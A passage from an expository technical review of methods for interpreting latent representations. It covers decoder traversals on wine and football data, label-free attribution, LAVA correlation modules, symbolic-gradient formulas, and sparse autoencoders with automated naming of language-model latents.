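| 6 | None | Not informative |

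Dimension 2 needs almost no interpretation because it can be named after its only strong feature, chlorides. Even that name is prior knowledge, since someone chose to measure chlorides and label the column. Dimension 1 is also fairly clear to anyone who knows that pH measures acidity.

Dimension 5 is more open to interpretation. "Flavour" is a broad name, and acidity affects flavour too. Lang and colleagues note in their background on the data that sugar makes wine denser and alcohol makes it less dense. Fermentation turns sugar into alcohol, so "how far fermentation went" would fit three of the four features at least as well as "flavour" does. The table supports both names equally, and choosing between them requires knowledge of wine.

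In another experiment, the team added the quality rating to the latent representation as an extra dimension and varied it in the same way. Alcohol responded most, with a variance of 0.54, followed by density (0.25), volatile acidity (0.17) and chlorides (0.14). The other features had variances of 0.05 to 0.09. The meaning of this dimension is known in advance because the tasters supplied its values. Lang and colleagues suggest that a winemaker could use the decoder to find combinations of features that might produce a better wine. But the decoder has learned which features accompany high ratings, and changing those features in a real wine might not improve it.

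The football data describe team performance at the 2018 World Cup, with 16 features and one row for each team in each of the 64 matches. Three of the six latent dimensions were informative:

- Dimension 1 affects distance covered, fouls and yellow cards. Lang and colleagues interpret it as physical exertion and disciplinary intensity.
- Dimension 2 affects goals and shots on target, which they call attacking play.
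- Dimension 3 affects possession, passes, pass accuracy, attempts, blocked shots and corners, which they describe as possession-based play and attacking build-up.

Dimension 1 could also reflect match length. Extra time adds half an hour in which players run further, commit more fouls and receive more cards. With only 102 training rows, a few long matches could have a considerable effect. Lang and colleagues describe their interpretations as consistent with domain knowledge, but they used that knowledge to choose the names, so the consistency is not independent evidence.

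### Digits and faces

For images, each row of the association matrix becomes a heatmap with one value per pixel. The model in these experiments had a capacity target but no penalty on total correlation, so they do not test the full bfVAE objective. On handwritten digits, seven dimensions were informative, and many of their heatmaps looked like several overlaid digits. One resembled a blend of 2 and 5, and moving along that dimension turned the image into a 2, a 3 or a 5. Another showed two slanted versions of a 3, which Lang and colleagues read as handwriting style. The heatmaps show where the strokes change, but readers need the images generated by moving along each dimension to see how the strokes change.

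On photographs of celebrities, the heatmap for one dimension was bright at the left and right sides of the face. After looking at the traversal, Lang and colleagues linked this dimension to the direction of the head. They named other dimensions "background", "skin complexity" and "forehead", and thought one seemed to encode gender. A heatmap can support "forehead" or "background" because those names refer to parts of the image. It gives much less support for gender, which is not a region, so that name relies on the viewer recognizing gender in the images, as in an ordinary traversal.

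### Traversals that leave the data

Every entry in an FVH-LT table depends on the decoder's output at points the encoder might never produce. Lang and colleagues prefer a range centred on the encoder's mean, but they used a fixed range from −15 to 15 for the synthetic, wine and football data. Under a standard Gaussian prior, a value beyond ±4 occurs about once in 16,000 draws. A small β may let the encoder use a somewhat wider range, but the decoder probably still had no training data in much of the fixed range.

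Some entries for the β-VAE on FA15 exceed 15, whereas a standardised feature has a variance of 1 in the data. This does little harm on the synthetic data, because the true relationships remain linear outside the observed range. The same may not hold for wine, where the grid might include combinations of sugar, alcohol and density that cannot occur.

A traversal can also reach representations that no image in the data has, even without using extreme values. Suppose a model encodes rotation as the cosine and sine of an angle, so that the representations of all images lie on a circle. An image at 0 degrees has the representation (1, 0). Raising only the sine to 1 gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. If the decoder draws a shape at 45 degrees, the encoder will represent the new image as about (0.71, 0.71), which differs from the original in both dimensions even though only one was changed.

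Leeb and colleagues use this effect to test a model without labels. They replace one latent value with another that the encoder produces for the data, decode the result, encode it again and record how much each dimension has changed. If h is the combined operation of decoding and encoding, z the original vector and z′ the altered one, the response of dimension k to a change in dimension j is

Mⱼₖ² = ½ E[(hₖ(z′) − hₖ(z))²].

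An entry Mⱼⱼ near 0 means that the encoder doesn't detect the change, usually because the decoder ignores the dimension. An entry near 1 means that it recovers almost all of the change. Large off-diagonal entries, such as those between the cosine and sine dimensions, suggest treating those dimensions as one block. If the encoder does not recover the vector at all, the traversal may have entered a "hole", a region where the encoder cannot map the decoder's output back to the latent vector that produced it.

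This test could show which entries in an FVH-LT table are based on unreliable reconstructions. It would not help name the latent dimensions, and Leeb and colleagues stress that one can find a representation's structure this way without being able to interpret it.

### From a picture to a claim that others can test

FVH-LT summarises how every feature responds across the whole dataset, whereas an ordinary traversal shows a few examples. It also identifies idle dimensions and lists the features that respond to each active dimension. It works with any decoder, even if the model wasn't designed to be interpretable, and requires no concept list or labelled examples.

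The list also lets others challenge a name. Anyone who sees that the first football dimension affects running, fouls and yellow cards can suggest "match length" instead of "exertion". They can then check whether the dimension is higher in matches that went to extra time, or whether it still varies among matches that ended after 90 minutes.

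## Explaining the encoder by attributions, neighbourhoods and formulas

Measurements on the decoder show which features respond when a latent dimension changes, but not which features of an input led the encoder to its representation. For a classifier, attribution methods such as SHAP answer a similar question about one chosen output, such as the probability that a photograph shows a cat. Choosing an output is easy when each one has a known meaning, but an encoder's outputs don't. If an encoder turns a photograph into 64 numbers, nobody can say in advance which of them is worth explaining, and explaining all of them gives 64 attribution maps to interpret.

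### Attributing the whole representation

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, avoid the choice by combining all the latent dimensions into one number. Let f be the encoder and x the input to explain. For any input x′, they compute the inner product of the two representations:

g(x′) = ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ = Σₖ fₖ(x) fₖ(x′).

The representation f(x) stays fixed while the attribution method varies x′, starting from x. Because g returns a single number, most standard attribution methods can explain it without modification. A feature gets a high score if it helps produce the input's representation.

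Suppose an encoder computes h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂ − x₃. The input (1, 1, 3) has the representation (3, −2), so

g(x′) = 3(2x₁′ + x₂′) − 2(x₂′ − x₃′) = 6x₁′ + x₂′ + 2x₃′.

Measured against an input of all zeros, the three features contribute 6, 1 and 6. These scores add up to 13, which is also 3² + (−2)², the squared length of the representation. This is an example of *completeness*. If the original attribution method has scores that add up to the output it explains, minus a baseline, then the label-free scores satisfy

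Σᵢ bᵢ = ‖f(x)‖² − b₀,

where bᵢ is the score of feature i and b₀ is the baseline, such as the value of g for a blank image.

Most attribution methods are linear in the function they explain. For these, the result equals a weighted sum of the separate maps for each dimension, where each dimension's weight is its own value, here 3 and −2. The method gets this sum from one calculation instead of one per dimension.

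Rotating the latent axes does not change inner products, so it does not change the scores. A model that stores a sprite's position along diagonal axes gets the same map as one that uses horizontal and vertical axes. The method therefore works even when the data cannot determine the axes, but for the same reason it cannot be used to explain what any single dimension stands for.

The weighting suits some encoders better than others. Crabbé and van der Schaar justify it on the grounds that a value of zero usually means an inactive neuron, which should not contribute. In a VAE, however, zero is the middle of the prior. If sprites of average size have the value 0 on the size dimension, the pixels that reveal their size receive no attribution from that dimension.

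To check the scores, the two researchers used encoders for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels or time steps with neutral values and measured how far the representation moved. It moved much further than when they replaced random ones.

### Explaining by training examples

An explanation can also consist of training examples that the encoder treats as similar to the input. Crabbé and van der Schaar adapt two families of methods to find such examples. *Loss-based* methods estimate how removing one training example would change the model's error on the input. An autoencoder's error also depends on its decoder, so the adapted version includes only the effect of changes to the encoder.

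*Representation-based* methods compare latent representations directly. The simplest lists the training examples nearest to the input in the latent space. Another, SimplEx, approximates the input's representation as a weighted average of training representations:

f(x) ≈ Σₙ wₙ f(xₙ), with weights that are not negative and add up to 1.

If an input has a weight of 0.7 on one image and 0.3 on another, the encoder places it between them, closer to the first. Rotating the latent axes does not change these results, but this is not guaranteed in general for loss-based methods.

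For 1,000 test inputs, the highest-ranked training examples belonged to the input's own class much more often than the lowest-ranked ones. Representation-based methods usually did better than loss-based ones. The class labels served only to check the results, and using the method doesn't require them. But the user has to work out what the listed examples have in common. Five handwritten 4s, for example, might share a slant, a stroke width or just the digit.

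The explanations also depend on the encoder's training task. The team trained three autoencoders on handwritten digits, one each to reconstruct images, remove noise and fill in missing pixels, and compared them with a classifier. The feature scores of any two models correlated at 0.31 to 0.44, and their scores for training examples at only 0.06 to 0.12. Encoders trained on different tasks therefore relied on partly different pixels and grouped the digits differently.

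### Saliency maps of disentangled dimensions

Combining all dimensions into one map would waste information if each dimension had a clear meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore tested whether maps for single dimensions become easier to tell apart as disentanglement increases. For both MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and dSprites, they trained 20 β-VAEs and 20 β-TCVAEs at each of three penalty strengths (β = 1, 5 and 10), which gave 120 models per dataset. The MNIST models had three latent dimensions and the dSprites models had six.

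For each dimension, the team used Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, to map how much each pixel contributed to the encoder's mean. They then correlated the saliency maps for each pair of dimensions and averaged over the pairs. If stronger disentanglement made dimensions rely on separate pixels, this average correlation would fall as β rises.

As β increased, the similarity of the maps barely fell on MNIST (rank correlation −0.15) and rose on dSprites (0.43).

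The team looked more closely at the model with the least similar maps for each dataset, but even these maps were hard to interpret. One dimension of the MNIST model responded to one image but not to a similar one. A dimension of the dSprites model highlighted the interior of one square but the edges of another. In other images, several dimensions highlighted the same region.

Factors can share features in the encoder, just as they can in the decoder. Suppose a square's left edge is in column 20 and its right edge is in column 30. Its horizontal position is the average, 25, and its width is the difference, 10. An encoder has to locate both edges to work out either the position or the width. A perfectly disentangled encoder could therefore have nearly identical attribution maps for the two dimensions, because the maps show where the information comes from, but position and width differ in how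 the encoder combines it.

A second measurement seems more favourable to disentanglement. For each pixel, the team calculated every dimension's share of the total score and took the entropy of these shares, which is zero if the pixel influences only one dimension. The entropy fell as β rose, with rank correlations of −0.56 on MNIST and −0.76 on dSprites. But it stayed fairly close to its maximum, so most pixels still influenced several dimensions. A strong penalty can also lower the entropy by making some dimensions inactive, and one of the six dimensions in the selected dSprites model did appear inactive.

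The experiment has two weaknesses. First, it uses β as a stand-in for disentanglement, which it doesn't measure, although Locatello and colleagues had found that the random seed often matters more than the penalty strength. Second, its black baseline image limits what the maps can show. Gradient SHAP multiplies each pixel's score by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so black pixels always score zero. Every dSprites map therefore stays within the white shape, even though a black pixel just outside the edge helps to locate the shape. This increases the overlap between maps at every β, so it doesn't by itself explain why the similarity rose.

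Dervishaj and colleagues found a positive link between disentanglement and interpretability in recommender systems. The result above is compatible with theirs because they measured which latent dimensions matter for a labelled factor, rather than which input features matter for a dimension.

### Correlations that recur across neighbourhoods

Attribution requires a function that maps inputs to representations. UMAP, a popular method for drawing two-dimensional maps of complex data, assigns each data point a position without learning an encoder. Stresec and Gonçalves (2026), in *LAVA*, explain such maps through neighbourhoods instead. Their method asks which input features vary together among points that are close to one another in the latent space. It has three steps:

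1. Place probes across the latent space and take the n data points nearest to each one. The placement follows the density of the data, and the neighbourhoods overlap.
2. Within each neighbourhood, compute the rank correlation between every pair of input features and drop its sign. If either feature has the same value in more than 75% of the points, set the correlation to zero.
3. Find a small number of correlation patterns, called *modules*, that recur in many neighbourhoods, and estimate how strongly each module is present in each neighbourhood.

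The 784 pixels of an MNIST image form 306,936 pairs, so nobody could read the correlations without the last step. It approximates the correlation of feature pair j in neighbourhood i by

Ĉᵢⱼ = maxₘ PᵢₘMₘⱼ,

where Mₘⱼ is the correlation in module m, and Pᵢₘ, between 0 and 1, is the module's presence in the neighbourhood.

Most methods of this type add their components together, but a sum of correlations can exceed 1, the highest possible correlation. For example, if two modules are fully present in a neighbourhood and contain correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 for the same pair of pixels, their sum is 1.1, while their maximum is 0.6. Training also gives nine times more weight to correlations that the modules overestimate than to those they underestimate. This discourages modules that average several neighbourhoods and so contain correlations that none of those neighbourhoods has.

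Of nine modules for a UMAP map of MNIST, the two most widespread captured patterns shared by the digits 3, 5 and 8, and by 4, 7 and 9. These groups make sense given how people write the digits. The method found them without labels, and the digits in a group don't have to be neighbours on the map.

Correlations don't measure the level of a feature. If one neighbourhood contains bright images and another dark ones, but the pixels vary together in the same way, LAVA cannot distinguish the two. It can therefore miss the difference that led the model to separate them.

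### How stable are the modules?

Stresec and Gonçalves repeated the procedure with different probe placements and different random starting points. To compare runs, they averaged each run's modules, weighted by presence, and computed the cosine similarity of the averages, which is 1 for identical patterns. Single runs with the same probes had a similarity of about 0.90 for MNIST and 0.98 for a set of kidney cells. When they averaged ten runs for each probe placement and compared the placements, the similarity was about 0.99 for MNIST and 0.997 for the kidney cells.

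These figures show that the overall pattern is stable, but the individual modules, which are what a reader looks at, varied more. One run could divide a digit into an upper and a lower loop, and another into a left and a right half, with almost the same average. For MNIST in particular, a measure of whether runs find the same modules was low. Stresec and Gonçalves regard the alternatives as equally valid ways of dividing one set of correlations. If so, a module is one of several possible descriptions, and naming it could suggest more than the data support. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which does add components together, produced more repeatable modules, but about half of its errors were overestimates, compared with less than 15% for LAVA.

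### A disease pattern in kidney cells

The kidney data contain about 225,000 cells from healthy donors and from patients with acute kidney failure or chronic kidney disease. Stresec and Gonçalves kept 1,000 genes, which they describe as the most variable, used neighbourhoods of 500 cells, and again chose nine modules.

Cells from patients did not form separate clusters on the map. But where module 4 was present, its strength correlated at 0.28 with the share of cells from patients with chronic kidney disease. The module's genes were over-represented in 21 biological pathways, including the responses to stress and to DNA damage, which earlier studies had linked to the disease. Stresec and Gonçalves conclude that LAVA can reveal relevant structure that the clusters do not show.

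The evidence for this conclusion is weak. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only 8% of the variation, and the team chose this module for its link to disease after comparing nine modules with three measures of disease. The neighbourhoods also share many cells, so they are not independent observations. In the pathway analysis, the team compared the module's genes with all 31,332 measured genes, although modules could only include genes from the 1,000 selected earlier. A pathway can then seem over-represented because the initial selection favoured its genes.

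The gene selection looks wrong. Of the 50 genes that matter most in module 4, 43 are on the X chromosome and the other seven are near one end of chromosome 1. The most variable genes in kidney cells should come from all over the genome, so the team may have accidentally selected genes by their position in the data table. LAVA could still have found real correlations among these genes, but the module would be a poor guide to the biology of the disease. Noticing such a problem takes prior knowledge of where genes are located. The stability tests could not have revealed it, because every run used the same genes.

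The method also uses prior knowledge explicitly. For MNIST, the team chose neighbourhoods of 3,000 images because at that size the neighbourhoods on the map best matched those in the original data. For the kidney cells, they chose a size of 500, based on the number of cells of each known type, to reveal differences within most cell types. They then used the disease labels and pathway databases to interpret the results.

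### Comparing modules with attributions

Stresec and Gonçalves also applied LAVA and label-free attribution to the same handwritten-digit autoencoder, which had four latent dimensions. They averaged the attribution maps of all images in a neighbourhood. The averages looked much like the digits, and the variation in scores between images was usually larger than the magnitude of the average score. LAVA's modules showed which patterns distant neighbourhoods had in common.

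This comparison favours LAVA, since Crabbé and van der Schaar designed their maps to explain single images, and nobody tested whether people understood either kind of explanation. Attribution analyses the encoder's calculation, while LAVA uses only the positions of the points and the original data, so its modules can include features that the encoder ignores but that vary together with features it uses. Stresec and Gonçalves consider this an advantage for scientific discovery, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to know how the encoder works.

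### Functions with parallel gradients

Neither a map nor a set of correlations shows how the encoder combines its inputs. A formula can, and Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest formulas as a more radical way to interpret latent spaces. The obvious approach is symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that reproduces a neuron's output. But a network that has learned a simple quantity g usually encodes it in a distorted form,

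f(x) = φ(g(x)),

where φ is some complicated invertible function. A formula for f would have to include the distortion. This is the same stretching that most identifiability theorems leave undetermined, and it has no meaning of its own.

Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, removes the distortion by comparing gradients. By the chain rule,

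∇f = φ′(g) ∇g.

The factor φ′(g) changes the length of the gradient but not the line along which it points. After scaling every gradient to length 1, one can search for a formula T that minimises the average of

‖ ∇T/‖∇T‖ − ∇f/‖∇f‖ ‖²

over the data, without knowing φ.

Suppose the quantity is g = x₁² + 2x₂² and the neuron outputs its cube, f = g³. At the point (1, 1), where g = 3, the gradient of g is (2, 4) and the gradient of f is 3g² = 27 times as long, (54, 108). Scaled to length 1, both gradients are (0.447, 0.894), so the formula x₁² + 2x₂² has an error of zero. The simpler formula x₁² + x₂² has a scaled gradient of (0.707, 0.707) and an error of 0.10, so the search can reject it without having to find the cube.

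Functions of the same quantity always have parallel gradients, but functions with parallel gradients are not always functions of the same quantity. For x between −1 and 1, let g = x², and let f be x² for x ≥ 0 and 2x² for x < 0. Their gradients always point in the same direction, but f is not a function of g, because g is 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1, while f is 2 at the first and 1 at the second. The converse does hold if one can move between any two inputs with the same g without changing g, a condition that Wetzel's proof omits. In *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, Patel and Wetzel (2025) accept that the search could return a formula that matches only piece by piece, but they did not see this in their experiments.

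The search uses a genetic algorithm, which builds formulas from variables, constants and basic operations, then repeatedly modifies and combines the best ones. It returns a list of formulas, from short and inaccurate to long and accurate. The right formula is often the one at which the error drops most steeply.

Wetzel first tested the method on classifiers that had learned a rule such as x₁² + 2x₂² > 1. By Wetzel's count, the search recovered the exact form of four of the six rules and approximated the other two well. One of these two was N/D > 1, where N and D are expressions in the inputs and D is positive, but the search returned N − D. Wetzel attributes this to an approximation of the division. The two formulas also describe the same boundary, because N/D > 1 exactly when N − D > 0, and class labels reveal only the boundary.

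Another experiment tested whether the formula describes the network or just the data. The classes differed in both x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, so either product was enough to tell them apart. Symbolic regression on the class labels found x₁x₂. The gradient method, applied to a trained network, found x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. This sum correlated strongly with the network's output, but neither product did alone. A formula that solves the same task as a network is therefore not necessarily an interpretation of it.

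### Recovering known laws

Patel and Wetzel applied the method to latent spaces, using Siamese networks with a single latent neuron. A Siamese network learns from triplets of inputs, two of which share a property that the third lacks. Training brings the representations of the matching pair together and pushes the third away. For a moving particle, the matching pair consists of its position and velocity at two moments on the same path. The network can match them by learning a quantity that stays constant along the path, such as energy.

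In all 12 experiments, the search found a formula equivalent or very close to the known one. Six of them are:

| System | Known invariant | Formula found |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 matrix | A₁₁A₂₂ − A₁₂A₂₁ (determinant) | A₁₂A₂₁ − A₁₁A₂₂ |
| Particle on a spring | ½v² + ½x² (energy) | v² + x² |
| Particle on a stiffening spring | ½v² + ½x² + ¼x⁴ (energy) | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
| Particle in an exponential potential | ½v² + ½x² + exp(x + 1) (energy) | v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684) |
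| Particle attracted to a centre | x₁v₂ − x₂v₁ (angular momentum) | x₂v₁ − x₁v₂ |
| Event in spacetime | t² − x₁² − x₂² − x₃² (interval) | x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − t² |

The differences in sign and scale are harmless. In the exponential case, doubling the known formula exp(x + 1) gives exp(x + 1.693), whose constant is close to the 1.684 that the search found.

A particle attracted to a centre conserves both energy and angular momentum, and the formula shows which of them the network used. For matrices, the network tended to learn the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. To make it learn the determinant, Patel and Wetzel built triplets in which all the matrices had the same trace. One could repeat this to find further invariants, each time holding constant those already found.

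These results come from favourable conditions. The inputs had no more than 16 variables, and the experiments concerned quantities that physicists and mathematicians already express in short formulas. Patel and Wetzel also selected the reported formula from each list by comparing the candidates with the known answer. Someone looking for an unknown law would have to rely on the drop in error, which is not always obvious. In one of Wetzel's classifier experiments, the correct formula was in a part of the list where the error hardly changed.

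The method also interprets one neuron at a time. If two neurons store h + v and h − v, it can recover both formulas, but it will not identify h and v as the underlying factors. Wetzel therefore recommends it for networks whose neurons are already disentangled. Patel and Wetzel's networks had only one latent neuron, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work on a VAE with several.

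### Knowledge in the operators and the examples

Patel and Wetzel say they aim to retrieve concepts without prior knowledge of them. The user doesn't have to list candidate concepts, but does decide which variables and operations may appear in the formula. Wetzel's experiments allowed addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sines and exponentials, in formulas with at most 30 parts. This choice affects the result. For the stiffening spring, one candidate formula replaced x² + ½x⁴ with exp(x²), which is almost the same for small x apart from a constant. At x = 0.5, the two expressions exceed their values at zero by 0.281 and 0.284. A search without exponentials could not have produced the second formula, and a reader who saw only that one might infer a different physical law.

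Whether the search can find a formula for an image feature depends heavily on the operations it can use. For example, a sprite's horizontal position is roughly the average column number of its white pixels, which a person can write in one line with a summation sign. The search has no summation operation, and a formula with 30 parts cannot include 4,096 pixels individually. Adding an operation that averages over columns would make the formula easy to find, but only someone who already suspected that position mattered would think of adding it.

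The triplets also contain knowledge, because pairing two moments from one path trains the network to find something that stays constant over time. The image pairs of Locatello and colleagues guided their models in a similar way.

### One dimension, three explanations

Suppose an encoder for a particle on a spring has one latent dimension, equal to v² + x², where v is velocity and x is position. For a particle at position 1 with velocity 2, the latent value is 5. Label-free attribution, measured against a particle at rest at the centre, gives position a score of 5 and velocity a score of 20. The scores add up to 25, the square of the latent value. For a particle at position 2 with velocity 1, the scores are reversed. Both explanations are correct, but someone who saw only one might conclude that the dimension mainly measures velocity, or mainly position.

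LAVA would look at particles with latent values near 5. Their positions and velocities lie close to a circle, and if the data cover the whole circle evenly, the correlation between the two is zero. LAVA would then find no pattern, even though position and velocity together determine the dimension exactly. If the data contained only positive positions and velocities, the correlation would be close to −1, because one falls as the other rises. LAVA would report the absolute value, which is close to 1. The gradient search would return v² + x², which covers both cases.

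For other data, the order of usefulness changes:

| Explanation | What it requires | When people can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | An encoder and a baseline input | The features form a picture, or are few and have names |
| Recurring correlations | Latent positions and the original data | The features that vary together form a visible shape or a known group |
| Formula | A neuron's gradients and a set of operations | A few meaningful variables combine in a short expression |

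A saliency map of a face can be useful at a glance, but a formula for the same neuron would be far too long to be. A table of 1,000 genes has no visual layout, so feature scores and correlations both become lists of genes that a biologist has to look up. Only the correlations show which genes vary together.

Readers need context to interpret even a short formula. Wetzel lists context as a condition for understanding an equation, alongside familiar building blocks and low complexity, but does not include it in the method. The equation λ = h/p is short, but it means little to someone who has not learned that λ is the wavelength of a particle and p its momentum. Similarly, a reader can recognise v² + x² as energy only if they know that x and v are position and velocity and have seen the formula before.

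## Sparse autoencoders and descriptions written by language models

A short formula can explain a neuron that combines position and velocity, but text has no such variables. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each layer represents every token as a vector of numbers, often thousands of them, called *activations*. Researchers usually interpret these vectors by first finding directions in the activations of unlabelled text, then naming those directions, mostly with the help of a second language model.

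### More concepts than neurons

Computing a concept activation vector for stripes requires pictures of stripes. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani et al., 2023) finds directions in image classifiers without such examples. It decomposes a layer's activations into singular vectors, which are the directions of greatest variation, and refines these by clustering.

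Singular vectors are all at right angles to each other, so a layer with 4,000 neurons has at most 4,000 of them. Language models seem to encode many more concepts than that. Their neurons also tend to be *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds to several concepts. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in a layer, but the directions are not all at right angles. The concepts interfere little with each other as long as few are present at once.

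A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these overlapping directions. It encodes a vector x of D activations as M latents, where M can be much larger than D, but only a few latents may be active for any one token. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give two common versions. One adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|.

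The other, TopK, has no penalty and sets all but the K largest latents to zero:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but encodes three concepts, along the directions

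d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

A token with only the first concept, at strength 2, has the activations (2, 0). The autoencoder can reconstruct them with a single latent, at a penalty of 2λ. Rotating all three directions by 60 degrees gives (0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87). Reconstructing (2, 0) then takes two latents with a value of 2 each, and the penalty is 4λ. Both reconstructions are exact, but if most tokens contain one concept at a time, the penalty favours the original directions. Sparsity thus singles out the original directions, as independence does in linear ICA.

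Choosing the directions requires no labels, but it assumes that meaningful concepts are rare. This is plausible for text, where most words and topics seldom occur. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the assumption may fail for board games, since a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

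### From examples to a tested name

Training produces latents with numbers instead of names, and there are often tens of thousands of them. Automated naming works as follows:

1. Run a large collection of text through the language model and the autoencoder, and record how strongly the latent responds to each token.
2. Select the passages with the highest values, and usually some with lower values or zeros for contrast.
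3. Give these passages to another language model, the *explainer*, with instructions to describe what the high-scoring ones have in common.
4. Use the description to predict the latent's activity on new passages, and compare the predictions with the actual values.

The last step has several versions. In *simulation* scoring, a language model predicts the latent's value at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. This takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source pipeline for the whole procedure and adds tests that take less compute. In *detection*, a language model reads the description and picks out the passages that should activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, it reads passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that should activate the latent.

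Peng and colleagues show a latent from an autoencoder trained on news headlines. The headlines that activate it include "Why are People In Mexico Taking To The Streets?" and others about riots, silence as protest and standing up for one's beliefs. The explainer's description was "protests or actions of dissent". To see how scoring works, compare this name with a plausible rival, "crowds in public places", on six invented headlines with invented activations:

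| New headline | Activation | Protest or dissent? | Crowd in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers march on the capital | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Clerk refuses to sign the order | 2 | Yes | No |
| Shareholders rebel over bosses' pay | 1 | Yes | No |
| Thousands line the marathon route | 0 | No | Yes |
| Museum buys a lost painting | 0 | No | No |
| Ten soups for autumn | 0 | No | No |

The description "protest or dissent" correctly predicts whether the latent is active for all six headlines. "Crowd in public" is right for three, no better than guessing. A looser test can miss this difference. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) have a language model write five sentences that fit a description and five that don't. The description passes if the first group has the higher average activation. In the table, headlines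 with a crowd have an average activation of 1.5 and those without have 0.75, so the wrong description, "crowd in public", would pass. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail threshold may be too simple.

### Concepts in the explainer and in the text

A sparse autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts, but the language model that describes its latents can only use concepts it learned from human writing. Peng and colleagues define a concept as a description in natural language and call a latent interpretable if its values match one. Under these definitions, a latent that tracks something real but unnamed would count as uninterpretable.

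*Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image representations and names the latents using CLIP's representations of words from a large vocabulary. The latents then serve as the units of a concept bottleneck model. The concepts come from unlabelled images, so they don't have to be listed before training, as they did for the original bottleneck models. However, their names must still come from the vocabulary.

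A description also reflects only the passages that researchers collected, so different collections can lead to different descriptions of the same latent. If no passage activates a latent, researchers classify it as dead. In some autoencoders for Gemma 2, an open model from Google, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that up to 29% of latents were dead by this standard. They sampled 1,850 of these and tried prompts based on the tokens that each latent promotes or suppresses in the model's output. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled latents in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result, and 9.1% of those in the feedforward parts of the layers.

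Many of these latents can respond to some input. But in 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was a start marker followed by a single token derived from the latent itself. A response to such a prompt is weak evidence that the latent plays a role in ordinary text.

### Names based on inputs and on effects

A name based on the inputs that activate a latent may not describe how the latent affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active mainly in passages about business and competition, but makes the model write more about war when amplified. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither conveys alone.

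They test two ways of describing effects. *VocabProj* takes the latent's direction v and computes

w = W_U LayerNorm(v),

where W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step before it. The explainer receives the tokens with the highest and lowest entries in w. *TokenChange* amplifies the latent while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. Both are much cheaper than searching a large collection of text for activating passages.

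To check the descriptions against outputs, the team let the model continue prompts such as "I think" while amplifying one latent, then repeated this with two other random latents. Another language model picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For autoencoders on Gemma 2's residual stream, it succeeded for 49% of descriptions based on activating inputs, 55% based on TokenChange and 57% based on VocabProj. On the test with new inputs, the ranking generally reversed. Descriptions that combined evidence from inputs and outputs usually did best on both tests.

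The team then compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 latents, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 latents. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the description based on outputs was more general. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. For one of these, the description based on inputs was about notable places and organisations, while the one based on outputs was about self-reflection and purpose. A description can therefore pass the tests without being the only reasonable one.

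The experiments covered more than 12,000 features in four models, so the overall pattern is fairly secure, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as noisy. Their methods can also describe only what tokens can express, so a latent that tracks a token's position in the text is hard to name.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues asked whether good descriptions of latents show that a network has learned something. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies they replaced every trained weight with random noise of the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised networks and sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model described these latents and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

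For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised networks largely overlapped, but in the smallest models the randomised networks scored clearly lower. As a control, the team replaced each token's usual vector in a trained network with fresh noise, so that the same token had a different vector each time it appeared. Scores fell to about chance. The test can therefore detect when latents have no consistent relation to the text, but it cannot be used to determine whether a relation comes from training.

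The likely explanation is that the latents were simple. A random network still maps the word "Paris" to similar activations each time, and an autoencoder can assign a latent to that pattern. The description "the word Paris" is then accurate and scores highly, even though the network has learned nothing about the city. To measure how simple the latents were, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. A low entropy means that the latent responds to only a few tokens. In trained networks, the entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, it tended to stay low.

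Some latents in trained models do look abstract. Peng and colleagues list one for the Byzantine Empire that responds to English, French and Spanish phrases with few words in common, including references to an "Eastern" empire that don't use the word "Byzantine". A single-token explanation doesn't fit this latent. Papers often measure quality by the average score over a whole autoencoder, but that average would not distinguish this latent from the one for "Paris".

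### Different seeds, different latents

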